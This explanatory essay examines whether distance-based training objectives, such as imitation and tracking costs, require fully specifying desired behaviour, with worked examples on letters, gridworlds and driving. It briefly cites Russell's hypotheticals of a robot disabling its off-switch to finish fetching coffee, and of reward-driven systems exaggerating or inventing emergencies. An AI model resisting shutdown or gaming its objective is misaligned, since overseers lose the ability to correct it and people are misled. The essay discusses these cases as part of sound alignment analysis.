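# Objectives defined by distance from desired behaviour, and whether that behaviour must be fully specified

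## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Designers need a score to train an AI system. Often the score measures a result, such as points in a game or clicks on a page. A distance objective instead measures how far the system's actions differ from reference actions, which stand for what the designers want it to do. Measuring that difference requires the desired action or something that stands in for it. The question is whether the designers must therefore describe the right behaviour for every situation in advance.

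Suppose an assistant program answers letters for its employer, and a supplier writes to ask for earlier payment. The assistant drafts a reply, and someone compares it with the reply the employer would have wanted to send. The score is zero if the two agree and rises the further the draft departs from the employer's reply. Training adjusts the assistant to lower its average score over many letters.

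The *situation* is the letter plus any other information the assistant has, such as earlier correspondence, the date and the state of the accounts. The *action* is the reply. A *policy* is a rule, written or learned, that gives an action, or the probabilities of several actions, in each situation. Engineers also call it a control law, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines as a function from a robot's current state and the time to a control input. The *reference action* is the reply the employer would want, and the *reference policy* is whatever produces that reply, which could be the employer herself, a book of form letters, a committee or another model.

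A *reward* is a number that training pushes up, and a *loss*, or cost, is a number that training pushes down. Either can be defined by distance from desired behaviour. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a reward that is large while a robot stays close to a desired trajectory and small when it strays. Reversing the sign of this reward turns it into a loss.

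### The general form

Write π for the agent's policy, ρ for the reference policy and d for the measure of difference. The distance objective is then

L(π) = the average, over situations s, of d( π(s), ρ(s) )

To compute this number, people must supply the reference ρ, the distance d, and the set of situations to average over.

The choice of situations is easy to overlook, but it changes the average distance. Suppose 90 of every 100 letters are routine and 10 are complaints, and the assistant's replies lie at a distance of 0.1 from the employer's on routine letters and 0.8 on complaints. The average is 0.17. If the test letters are instead split equally between the two kinds, the average is 0.45, even though the assistant is the same. The choice of distance d matters at least as much. "We will pay on Friday" and "we will not pay on Friday" are one word apart if d counts words, but about as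 far apart as two replies can be if d compares decisions.

Osa and colleagues write the problem of imitation learning, which means training a policy to reproduce a demonstrator's actions, in a slightly more general way:

π* = arg min D( q(φ), p(φ) )

Here φ stands for features of the behaviour, q for the distribution of those features when the expert acts, and p for their distribution when the learner acts. The best policy π* minimises D. They call D a "similarity measure", but the learner minimises it, so it must measure difference. The features can be the robot's state, some other measurement, or raw pixels, depending on the problem. For the assistant, they might be the words of the reply, its tone, or only whether it says yes. So part of choosing a distance is first choosing which aspects of the behaviour to compare.

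### The thermostat and the standard model

The oldest objectives of this kind come from control engineering. Gammelli and colleagues describe classical feedback control as a loop that measures the system's output y, subtracts it from the desired reference r, and turns the error e = r − y into a correction. An engineer can judge a controller over time by summing the squared errors, which gives a *tracking cost*.

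Set a thermostat to 20 °C and read the room three times, once with heater A and once with heater B.

| Reading | Heater A | Squared deviation | Heater B | Squared deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 °C | 9 | 18 °C | 4 |
| 2 | 19 °C | 1 | 19 °C | 1 |
| 3 | 20 °C | 0 | 19 °C | 1 |
| Sum | | 10 | | 6 |

Heater B has the lower total squared deviation, even though it never reaches the set point and heater A does. Squaring makes a three-degree miss count nine times as much as a one-degree miss. Without squaring, the heaters would tie at four degrees of total deviation each.

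The textbook version also has weights. If a house's nursery is one degree off and its hallway three, equal weights give a total squared error of 1 + 9, most of it from the hallway. Giving the nursery a weight of ten changes the total to 10 + 9. Gammelli and colleagues leave the designer to choose the weights based on an understanding of the system and its purpose, with larger weights on whatever matters more. So even when the reference is a number on a dial, people supply the weights as well.

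The thermostat's cost compares temperatures, which are *results* of what the heater does, while the assistant's loss compares replies, which are *actions*. The tracking cost that Gammelli and colleagues give for robots includes both kinds of comparison. One term measures how far the robot's state deviates from a planned state, and the other measures how far its control input deviates from a planned input. The engineer first computes the plan, a nominal trajectory that does best by some chosen criterion, and then builds a controller that stays near it. A reference can therefore come from optimising an ordinary objective in an earlier step, and a mistake in that objective would carry over into the reference.

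Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, treats the tracking cost as one case of what he calls the standard model of AI. In this model, people define an objective and the machine does the rest, and the machine counts as intelligent to the extent that one can expect its actions to achieve the objective. In the *New York Times*, Russell (2019) grouped autopilots that "minimize deviations from level flight" with retailers who choose store locations to maximise shareholder return. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) describes the standard model's objective as "fixed" and "known". He counts even thermostats as agents, since an agent in AI is anything that perceives and acts. Rohin Shah, summarising Russell's book *Human Compatible*, wrote that the cost function in control theory is "typically deviation from some desired behavior".

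Russell thinks the standard model is a mistake. He argues that outside artificial settings such as a Go board, people are very unlikely to be able to state their objectives completely and correctly. The *value-specification problem* is the difficulty of stating what people want completely and precisely enough for a machine to pursue it. King Midas, the stock example, wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and forgot that "everything" included his food and his daughter. Russell's modern example is the algorithm that selects posts to maximise clicks and ends up making its users more predictable, because predictable users click more. The extent of the damage is less clear than the *New York Times* article suggests. There he called such algorithms "disastrous for democratic systems", but in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he wrote only that the effect may be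 contributing to polarisation.

In another of Russell's examples, which bears more directly on distance objectives, a superintelligent climate-control system must return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and decides to do so by removing the human population. Its objective is a set point, like the thermostat's. It goes wrong because the set point specifies a state of the world but not how to reach it. If the loss had compared the system's actions with those of a decent environment ministry, the same plan would have had a very high loss. A distance between actions is therefore less open to Russell's complaint than a distance between results, although it still belongs to his standard model as long as people fix the reference behaviour in advance.

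### Why a distance looks attractive

Suppose the employer runs a charity and, instead of comparing letters, rewards the assistant with the money that each letter brings in. This reward has no upper limit. A letter that exaggerates the charity's work may raise more than an honest one, and a letter that invents an emergency may raise even more, so training will push the assistant towards such letters as long as they bring in more money. The distance loss would penalise the invented emergency however much it raised, because it departs from the letter the employer would have sent.

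A distance also cannot be less than zero. A thermostat that reads 20, 20 and 20 is at distance zero from its target, and no other thermostat can do better. Likewise, an assistant that matches the reference in every situation cannot improve its score.

The employer seems to get by without a list of values. She never writes down that honesty matters, or how much money she would give up for it, but her letters are honest, so an assistant that matches them will be honest too. Osa and colleagues observe that, in practice, a teacher can often demonstrate a behaviour more easily than engineer it by hand. They give driving a car and tying knots as examples of tasks that an expert can demonstrate but for which a reward is hard to write.

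The floor is also a limitation, because the agent cannot score better than its reference. Gammelli and colleagues describe a robot that should cross a city as fast as possible and has an expert's routes to learn from. If the robot takes a quicker street that the expert ignored, a loss that compares their turns counts this as an error, while a reward for short travel time counts it as an improvement.

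A floor on the loss also doesn't limit what an agent might do to reach it. Russell's *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence* describes a robot that must fetch the coffee. The task has a definite end, but the robot disables its off-switch because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. This objective is again about a result. If an assistant's loss instead depended on how far its conduct was from the employer's own, disabling the switch would raise the loss, but only if the comparison covered everything the assistant did. If it covered only the text of the replies, disabling the switch would not raise the loss.

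### When the reference is a set of probabilities

The loss cannot always reach its minimum of zero. Suppose the employer gets many similar invitations to speak and accepts about half of them, with no pattern that anyone can find. If the loss compares single replies, the assistant will disagree with her about half the time whatever it does, and so would a perfect copy of her deciding afresh. It makes more sense to compare her probability of accepting with the assistant's.

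The usual measure for this is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the possible actions x,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

For each action, take the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, weight it by P, and add up the results. Let P be the employer, who accepts with probability 0.5, and Q the assistant, which accepts with probability 0.9. Then

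KL(P‖Q) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51

Now swap the two:

KL(Q‖P) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37

The number has changed even though the employer and the assistant have not, so KL divergence is not strictly a distance. The distance between two towns, for example, is the same in both directions. But like a distance, KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, which is the property that makes the objective appealing. KL(P‖Q) is infinite when the employer sometimes takes an action to which the assistant gives zero probability. KL divergence can replace d in the general form if ρ(s) and π(s) stand for distributions over replies.

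### Three senses of "specify"

The claim that designers must specify the desired action can mean several things, some much more demanding than others.

The employer might write rules such as "pay suppliers within thirty days" or "decline all invitations for Sundays". Each rule fixes the reference action for every letter it covers before any letter arrives. A *full specification* is an explicit description that fixes the desired action in every situation the agent could meet. Russell discusses a similar kind of written description in the *New York Times* article, where he objects to designs that are safe only if people "write down our objectives completely and correctly", though he is referring to objectives rather than actions.

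She might instead provide a procedure that someone can consult. The simplest is to bring her the letter and ask. Nobody has described the right replies in advance, and she may not know how she would answer a letter she has never imagined, but she can produce a reference action once she sees it. The planning step in robot control is also such a procedure. The engineer keeps no table of correct motions for every possible task, and computes a motion when the robot needs one.

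Or she might hand over a folder of five hundred old letters with the replies she sent. The folder gives the reference action in five hundred situations, but not the reply to the next letter. This sense is closest to imitation learning as Osa and colleagues describe it, where the expert's demonstrations replace a written program.

In practice she would probably combine a few firm rules, the folder for ordinary business and a standing instruction to ask when in doubt. Computing the loss on a particular letter requires a reference action for that letter, and any of the three can supply one. Only the rule has to exist before anyone knows what the letter will say.

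## Must the desired action be written down for every situation?

The employer's rules, her folder of old letters and her own answers can each supply a reference action. The obvious objection to distance objectives is that none of these sources is enough unless it gives the right reply to every letter that could arrive.

1. Designers can compute an agent's distance from the desired action only if they have the desired action.
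2. The agent may have to act in any situation.
3. Giving the desired action in every situation means specifying the behaviour fully.

Therefore a distance objective needs a full specification.

The conclusion would be damaging, because hardly anyone thinks people can write a full specification for an agent with a wide range of tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014), thought it "extremely difficult" to specify how a superintelligence should behave in the world in general, since this would mean settling every trade-off in every situation that could arise. Economists call such a specification a *complete contingent contract*, which *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) defines as one that implements the desired behaviour in all states of the world. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) lists reasons why people routinely fail to write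 one: there are too many possible states, some can't be observed or verified, it may be impossible to describe them all unambiguously, and writing the contract costs too much. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) also calls complete contracts practically infeasible for AI systems. So a defender of distance objectives has to find a false premise in the argument, rather than just promise a more thorough specification.

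### A grid where the objection holds

For some tasks the objection is right. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox uses a *gridworld*, a board on which an agent moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right. The agent should reach a goal cell in as few moves as possible from wherever it starts. One reward Knox discusses is 0 for a move towards the goal and −1 for any other move. This is a distance objective because the reference action is a move towards the goal, the distance is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and the reward is the distance with its sign reversed.

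Knox labels this reward misaligned because its total counts wrong moves, while the purpose was to save time. On an open board the two are nearly equivalent, since a move away from the goal adds exactly two moves, itself and the one that undoes it. But the accuracy of the count depends on how well the designer knows which moves are right. Knox asks what happens if someone moves the goal, or if the designer has misunderstood which actions lead to it.

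On a five-by-five grid with one goal cell, a designer who writes down the desired action for every cell must know the right move in the other 24. Eight cells share a row or column with the goal and have one right move. The other sixteen have two, because the agent can close either the horizontal or the vertical gap first. The reward that Knox calls aligned is −1 for every move until the agent reaches the goal. The total reward is the negative of the travel time, and the designer only has to specify the goal cell.

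If the goal moves from the top right corner to the top left, the list of correct moves changes in every cell. An agent that still trains on the old table will walk to the empty top right corner and score perfectly against that table. With the travel-time reward, the designer changes only one entry.

A wrong entry in the table causes a similar problem. Suppose the designer forgets about a wall and writes "right" in a cell where the wall blocks the way. An agent that pushes against the wall forever loses nothing, but one that correctly goes round it loses a point. Under the travel-time reward, she doesn't need to know about the wall, because an agent that keeps pushing against it loses a point with every attempt.

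She could try replacing the table with a rule that counts a move as right if it reduces the number of cells between the agent and the goal. This works on an open board and requires only the goal's location, so she doesn't have to specify any more for the distance objective than for the travel-time reward. The rule fails once there are walls, because the shortest path around a wall can begin with a step away from the goal. So she needs the table's 24 entries only if no short rule gives the right move, or if she hasn't found one that does.

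In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) measure the size of a goal by the number of facts it names, and the size of a reward by the number of pairs of a fact and an action to which it gives a nonzero value. By this measure, the goal cell has size one. The distance reward has size 56, because 40 of the 96 possible moves are right and the other 56 get −1. But the measure depends on how the reward is written. A reward of −1 for every move has size 96, while a single positive reward for finishing at the goal, combined with a discount on later rewards, has size one and also favours the fastest route.

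A short specification can leave out something that matters. Rani and colleagues call an objective *underspecified* if behaviour other than the target would also be optimal. If the designer specifies only the goal cell, the agent has 70 equally short routes between opposite corners. Any of them will do if the designer cares only about speed, but only 34 are acceptable if the agent should also avoid the centre cell.

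A reference can also leave such choices open. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) considers tasks that consist of a set of acceptable policies. On the five-by-five board, a table with one move per cell picks one of 65,536 equally fast policies and penalises the others. If the table lists both moves wherever two are equally fast, all of those policies are at distance zero.

Knox advises designers to specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them. This works well on the grid because the outcome is a single cell. It is harder to do on a road. Knox and his co-authors found nine published reward functions for autonomous driving under which they could compare a drive that crashes halfway with a car that stays parked, and seven of them gave the crash a higher total. In Knox's illustration, a car earns +1 for each of four stretches of progress and −1 for the crash, so it ends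 with 3 points, while the parked car gets 0. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes an engineer who expects her robot to meet mostly grass and dirt paths and builds its reward from those two kinds of ground, which leaves the reward for any other kind unspecified.

A reward that scores moves can also fail if it counts right moves instead of wrong ones. If the agent gets +1 for each move towards the goal and 0 otherwise, it can step back and forth forever and collect a point on every second move. The distance version doesn't reward this loop, because its total can't rise above zero.

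### Samples in place of a description

The designer of the grid has to work out the reference actions herself, but in much of machine learning they come from people who have never described how they choose. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, points out that systems for object recognition, translation and transcription copy human labellers, translators and transcribers. Nobody wrote down the right translation of every sentence, but the designers still have a translation for each training sentence, so the premise that they need the desired action looks safe.

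It looks less safe when the desired behaviour is a set of probabilities. Suppose the employer gets many similar requests for a discount. She grants 80% of them (action A) and refuses 20% (action B), with no pattern that anyone can find. She has never worked out these percentages, and the folder holds only her individual decisions, so the target, a distribution P, appears nowhere in it.

The usual loss in this case is *log loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the assistant gave to the action she took. An assistant that gave her action a probability of 0.5 has a loss of −ln 0.5 = 0.693. The unit is the *nat*, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. If Q is the assistant's distribution, the expected log loss on a decision drawn from P is

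−Σ P(x) ln Q(x)

For every action x, ln Q(x) = ln P(x) − ln( P(x)/Q(x) ). Putting this into the sum gives

−Σ P(x) ln Q(x) = −Σ P(x) ln P(x) + Σ P(x) ln( P(x)/Q(x) ) = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

The term H(P) is the *entropy* of P, which measures how unpredictable the employer is. The other term is the KL divergence of the assistant from the employer. Training changes Q but not P, so the entropy stays fixed, and whenever the expected log loss falls, the divergence falls by the same amount.

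| Assistant's probability of A | Expected log loss | Entropy of the employer | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| 70% | 0.526 | 0.500 | 0.026 |
| 80% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.640 | 0.500 | 0.140 |

The trainer can't compute the expected loss without knowing P, but can average the log loss over past decisions. The assistant that minimises this average gives A a probability equal to its share of those decisions. With 1,000 independent decisions, that share will usually be within about 2.5 percentage points of 80%. So the trainer can use samples alone to bring the assistant close to a distribution that nobody has written down.

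The result also holds for more than two actions. *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (2021) proves that the lowest possible expected log loss equals the entropy of the outcome given the available information, and that the true distribution achieves it. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) calls the KL term the "reducible error", the part that more data and a larger model can remove.

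More information can lower the entropy as well. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty that more context would resolve from uncertainty that no context would. If the employer gives discounts to customers who pay on time, an assistant with the payment records can predict her decisions, which would otherwise look random. Majumdar argues that some uncertainty remains in creative writing however much context the model has, because correctness depends on subjective factors with no fixed value.

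The premise is partly right, because samples let the trainer *minimise* the distance but don't directly give its size. A log loss of 0.526 is close to perfect if the employer's entropy is 0.500 and poor if it is 0.1, and the loss alone doesn't show which is the case. But training only requires knowing which of two assistants is closer, and the difference between their expected losses equals the difference between their divergences.

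### A target policy that stays hidden

Log loss still requires someone to perform the desired behaviour, which people can't always do. An expert may be unable to steer a robot with many joints through a movement but still recognise which of two attempts comes closer to it. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli asked whether a learner could find a target policy from such judgements alone (*A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, 2012).

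Their learner starts two policies in the same state, runs each for a short time and shows both runs, or *trajectories*, to an expert. The expert picks the trajectory closer to what the target policy would have produced. The learner has no access to the target policy or to the task's reward, which the researchers used only to evaluate the result.

To learn from the answers, it needs a model of how the expert chooses. Wilson and colleagues define the difference between two trajectories as the sum, over time steps, of the difference in state plus the difference in action. Let d(ξ) be the average difference between a trajectory ξ and the trajectories that the target policy would produce from the same start. The probability that the expert prefers ξ₁ to ξ₂ is then

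Φ( ( d(ξ₂) − d(ξ₁) ) / σ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ sets how often the expert errs. With σ = 1, the value in their experiments, an expert who sees trajectories at distances 2 and 3 from the target picks the closer one about 84% of the time. If the distances are equal, the choice is a coin flip.

The learner uses this model to infer the target policy from the answers. It starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible target policies. After each answer, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the policies that would make that answer likely. The exact calculation is intractable, so the learner approximates it with randomly sampled policies and adopts the most probable of them.

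Wilson and colleagues also tried to save the expert's time by choosing questions carefully. One method draws two policies from the learner's current beliefs and uses them in a question if they behave differently enough. Another, about ten times slower to compute, generates many candidate questions and picks the one whose answer should change those beliefs the most. The researchers compared both methods with random questions on four simulated tasks: swinging a two-link robot into a handstand, driving an underpowered car out of a valley, balancing a pole on a cart, and keeping a bicycle upright.

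The learner found the target policy in all four tasks, even with random questions. In the car task, 50 questions from the slower method did as well as more than 500 random ones. In the handstand task, 25 random questions were enough, so the slower method had little room to do better.

So an agent can minimise its distance from a policy that no one has shown it. But the evidence has a large gap, because the "expert" was a program that held a hand-designed target policy and compared trajectories using the same distance formula that the learner assumed. Someone had written the target down, although not for the learner. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, who collected comparisons in much the same way, remark in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that the earlier method assumes a distance to an unknown linear target policy and "is never tested with real human feedback".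 The earlier experiments show that comparisons can reveal a hidden target when the answers depend on distance from one, but a person comparing two clips may have no complete target policy in mind.

Later methods tend to infer a hidden reward instead. Christiano and colleagues fitted a reward function to real people's comparisons, and *CRED* (2026) uses comparisons to infer a reward's weights. It is also harder to choose each question as learning proceeds when working outside a simulation. According to *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025), developers typically collect preferences in fixed batches and use them to train reward models.

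The handstand result also depends on what was assumed before the first question. Each answer is a choice between two options and carries at most one bit, so 25 answers can distinguish at most about 34 million possibilities. The policy had twelve numerical parameters, and allowing just ten values for each gives a trillion policies. Many of these presumably behave alike, but the answers could not have identified a good one without the assumed form of the policy and a prior that favoured small parameter values.

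### Consulting a reference without having a description

A general-purpose agent may have to act in any situation, at least in the sense that its designers can't list the situations in advance. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research organisation, calls for agents that behave as intended even in situations their programmers never envisioned. Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by confining the agent. Bostrom thought it might be feasible to specify how a superintelligence should behave in one situation and to motivate it to stay there. A thermostat is confined, but an assistant that answers letters is not, since even a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰⁰ possible strings of 100 words.

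Almost none of these letters will ever reach the employer. The trainer estimates the average distance from a sample of letters, so it needs reference actions only for those. Likewise, an agent on the grid that always starts in one corner and heads for the opposite one makes eight moves on a shortest route, so someone directing it at each step would give eight answers rather than 24.

She would also cope when the goal moved, because she could see it and point to its new position. The table went wrong because it recorded her earlier answers without her ability to produce new ones.

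Someone can give the desired action in any situation without having fully specified the behaviour beforehand. An employer can answer any letter brought to her, although no document contains all her answers. A judge can rule on whatever case comes to court, even though the statutes don't settle every case. Ordinary contracts depend on people being able to decide such questions as they arise. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* describes contracts as leaving some contingencies open, and proposes research on AI that could replicate how people connect an incomplete contract with the external structure that supports it.

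A full specification is an explicit description, so the employer's brain doesn't count as one, even though it will produce a reply to any letter. Nobody can work out next year's replies by examining her neurons. Designers can still use her as a reference policy without being able to write that policy out.

How much a reference person helps depends on whether designers can consult her. Ernest Davis, a critic of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, suggested using people who are dead, so that the AI could not manipulate them. Designers would choose a group of admirable people and instruct the AI not to do anything that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. Nobody would have to describe these people's ethics, because the AI could read their biographies. Davis offered this as a minimal standard and granted that it requires an AI with a very powerful understanding. *Superintelligence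 20*, a reading-group post, quotes his proposal.

However, the dead can't correct a guess about what they would have disapproved of, whereas the employer can correct the assistant's guess about what she would write. One reader of the post also suspected that Davis was "sneaking a lot" into the word "disapprove", and another thought that he had greatly underestimated the moral questions people have not yet considered.

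Using a person as the reference has limits too. The employer has time for only so many letters, and she may answer the same one differently on different days. If a letter raises something she has never thought about, she may have no settled view for the assistant to discover, and she will partly decide her reply on the spot. Although that reply didn't exist before someone asked for it, it can still serve as a reference action.

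### What still has to fix the action

The argument therefore does not show that a distance objective needs a full specification. It shows only that something other than the reference must determine the policy's action in situations where nobody consulted the reference, since a policy gives an action in every situation.

Suppose the assistant trains on the 500 letters in the folder, none of them from a journalist. Two assistants may give identical replies to all 500, and so have the same training loss, yet when a journalist writes, one declines to comment and the other encloses the accounts. Collecting the employer's replies to another 500 suppliers probably wouldn't distinguish them either.

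In Wilson and colleagues' experiments, the prior and the form of the policy filled such gaps. In a neural network, the architecture, the earlier training and the procedure that adjusts the network to the examples fill them. People choose all of these, but they seldom consider journalists when they do. The quality of the resulting replies depends on how the system generalises beyond its examples.

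The employer can narrow the gap by telling the assistant to ask her whenever a letter is unlike those in the folder. This instruction is much shorter than a list of replies, and it also specifies what to do with letters that nobody foresaw. But the assistant must decide which letters count as unlike the others. An assistant that compares only length and tone may not distinguish the journalist's polite request for the accounts from a supplier's letter.

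## What a limited set of examples leaves undetermined

Both assistants had matched every reply in the employer's folder, but one declined to comment to the journalist and the other enclosed the accounts in its reply. We can count how many possible assistants match every reply in the folder.

Suppose the assistant can only accept or decline, and notes ten yes-or-no facts about each letter, such as whether it comes from a supplier, whether it mentions money and whether the writer has written before. It can then tell apart 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of letter. A policy assigns one reply to each kind, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ policies. If the folder holds the employer's replies to 200 different kinds, a policy with zero loss must match her on those 200 but can give either reply to each of the other 824. That leaves 2⁸²⁴ policies with zero loss, a number with 249 digits.

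Each new example halves this number, but for any kind of letter outside the folder, exactly half of the remaining policies still accept and half decline. An assistant that picked one of these policies at random would agree with the employer on new kinds of letter about half the time, however many of her replies it had memorised.

Real learners usually do better because they don't pick a policy at random. Suppose the assistant considers only policies that depend on a single fact, such as "accept if the letter comes from a supplier". There are 22 of these: two for each fact, plus "always accept" and "always decline". The employer's decision on any letter rules out half of them, so five well-chosen letters can be enough to single one out. But this works only if the employer decides on one fact. If she weighs two, her policy is not among the 22, and the assistant won't find it however many examples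 it sees.

A neural network has no such list, but its design and training make some policies easier to reach than others, and it tends to end up with an easy one that fits the examples. In this sense, the learner specifies part of the policy. In the toy case, the employer made 200 of the 1,024 yes-or-no choices that define the policy, and the learner makes the other 824.

The learner may choose well. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, list this as an attraction of imitation because a trained model can often handle situations the expert never covered if they share some structure with the demonstrations. Whether a new letter shares the *relevant* structure depends on how the employer makes decisions, and the assistant has to guess that.

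### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

The assistant's replies also affect which letters come next. If it wrongly promises a supplier that payment will arrive on Friday, the supplier may write on Monday to ask where the money is. The folder contains no such letter, because the employer doesn't make promises she can't keep. With no example to go by, the assistant is more likely to make another mistake.

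Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage, which Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. It applies to *behavioural cloning*, the plainest form of imitation learning, in which a model learns to predict the demonstrator's action from a fixed record. Let a task have T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the average rate at which the agent departs from the demonstrator, measured in the situations that the demonstrator meets. If J is the total expected cost of a policy, then

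J(π) ≤ J(ρ) + T²ε

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the last term is 100. Since the cost of each step is at most 1, an agent that matches the demonstrator 99% of the time could still go wrong at every step.

Suppose a route has 100 steps, and a driver trained to copy a demonstrator always takes the wrong road at the first step but would copy the demonstrator perfectly at the other 99. Its average error on the demonstrator's route is 1%. But when it drives on its own, it never reaches the rest of that route, and if it can't cope with the wrong road, all 100 steps go badly.

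Other cases are milder. If the agent has a 1% chance of error at each step and never recovers from its first error, about 37 of the 100 steps go wrong on average. Ross and colleagues also cite Kääriäinen's example of a program that predicts a sequence, using each prediction to make the next. With the same error rate and number of steps, that program makes about 29 mistakes on average. If mistakes did not affect later steps, the expected number would be one.

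Their remedy, called DAgger (for Dataset Aggregation), is to ask the expert about the situations the agent reaches. The method first trains a policy on ordinary demonstrations, then runs it and asks the expert for the right action in each situation that comes up. It adds the answers to the data set, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats the cycle. In the letters example, the assistant would show the employer the supplier's Monday complaint and add her reply to the folder.

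For DAgger, Ross and colleagues prove a bound of the form

J(π) ≤ J(ρ) + uTε + a constant

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. A driver who drifts within a lane can steer back, so u is small. A driver who goes over a cliff can't recover, and u may be as large as T. With the same ε and T, the middle term is 1 if u is 1, 10 if u is 10, and 100 if u is 100, which is no better than cloning. The number of training rounds must also grow roughly in proportion to uT.

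The comparison between 100 and 1 probably overstates DAgger's advantage, because ε measures a different error in each bound. For cloning, it is the error in situations the demonstrator reached, while for DAgger it is the error of the best available policy in situations the successive trained policies reached. The error in DAgger's bound may be harder to keep at 1%.

DAgger also needs an expert who keeps answering questions. Ross and colleagues found that it did better than earlier methods on a kart-racing game, with a human expert, and on *Super Mario Bros.*, where the expert was a near-optimal planning program. A planning program can keep supplying answers indefinitely, but the employer would have to spend time on work she hired the assistant to avoid.

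### How much of the compounding is real

For years, researchers thought the factor T² was unavoidable when learning from a fixed record. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning can avoid it if the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same situation and the learner uses log loss. The learner must also be able to represent the demonstrator's policy, and its policies must share their parameters across steps.

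Let n be the number of complete demonstrations and |Π| the number of policies the learner considers. Ignoring constant factors, the older analysis bounds the extra cost by T² ln|Π| / n, and the new one bounds it by T ln|Π| / n. With about 22,000 candidate policies, ln|Π| is about 10. After 1,000 demonstrations of T = 100 steps each, the older bound is about 100 and the new one is about 1.

The older argument starts with the error rate at a single step and multiplies it by T twice, once because there are T chances to make a mistake and once because one mistake can spoil all the later steps. Foster and colleagues instead bound the chance that the agent departs from the demonstrator anywhere in a run. This chance shrinks in proportion to ln|Π| / n, and a departure makes a run worse by at most T, so the factor T enters only once. In the example of the driver who misses the first junction, a thousand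 demonstrations show the same choice at that junction a thousand times, so a learner that fits them will almost certainly get it right.

Foster and colleagues also prove that asking the expert during training can't improve on this guarantee without further assumptions about the learner's policies. They still think asking is likely to help in practice, and that existing theory is too coarse to capture the benefit. The T² growth can return if the demonstrator acts partly at random, unless the task meets a condition similar to DAgger's.

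They tested the theory by training agents to copy experts in a simulated walking task and an Atari game. The agents' shortfall, scaled for the length of the run, didn't grow as runs got longer. Simple experiments with language generation gave broadly similar but less clear-cut results.

The learner often can't represent the demonstrator's policy, though. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the resulting error from errors due to too few demonstrations or a poor search among policies. More data and computing power can reduce only the other errors. For example, a self-driving car may be unable to recognise the hand gestures a human driver responds to at an intersection, so it will inevitably make some mistakes there. The demonstrations don't show which of these mistakes are harmless and which lead to a crash, because the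 human driver never made them.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that such an agent must try things out in its environment to learn which mistakes are costly. They prove that it can avoid quadratic growth by practising from situations in the demonstrations, provided its available policies come close enough to the best ones in those situations. Practising from other situations that the agent can reach with a good policy of its own can also help. An imitator can therefore sometimes learn without further access to the expert, but it may then need to interact with its environment.

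### The right action for the wrong reason

A learner can also match the demonstrator by relying on something that accompanies her decision without causing it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a neural network that learns to drive from images showing both the road and the dashboard. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the network learns to brake when the light is on. This fits the demonstrations well, but when the network drives the car itself, it fails to brake for a pedestrian because the light is off, and the light stays off because the network hasn't braked. A network that can't see the dashboard drives better because it has to rely on the road.

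The employer's folder could mislead an assistant in a similar way. Suppose she stamps "closed" on every letter she declines. An assistant that learns from scans of these letters can match all her decisions by checking for the stamp. New letters have no stamp, so an assistant that relies on it will accept them all.

Holding back 50 letters as a test wouldn't reveal the problem, because those letters have the stamp too. De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in results that Wang and others had published on two driving policies in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, only one of which saw the car's recent positions.

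| | Perplexity on held-out demonstrations | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The policy with the history had lower perplexity, meaning it predicted the demonstrator better, but it had almost twice as many collisions and covered about half the distance.

De Haan and colleagues added the demonstrator's previous action to what the agent sees in five control tasks. In the Atari games, it appeared as a small number on the screen. Demonstrators often repeat their last action, so this number is a good predictor of the next one. Policies trained with and without it had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. But when the policies performed the tasks themselves, those with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or never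 caught up. In Pong, the extra information lowered both the loss on held-out demonstrations and the score in the game.

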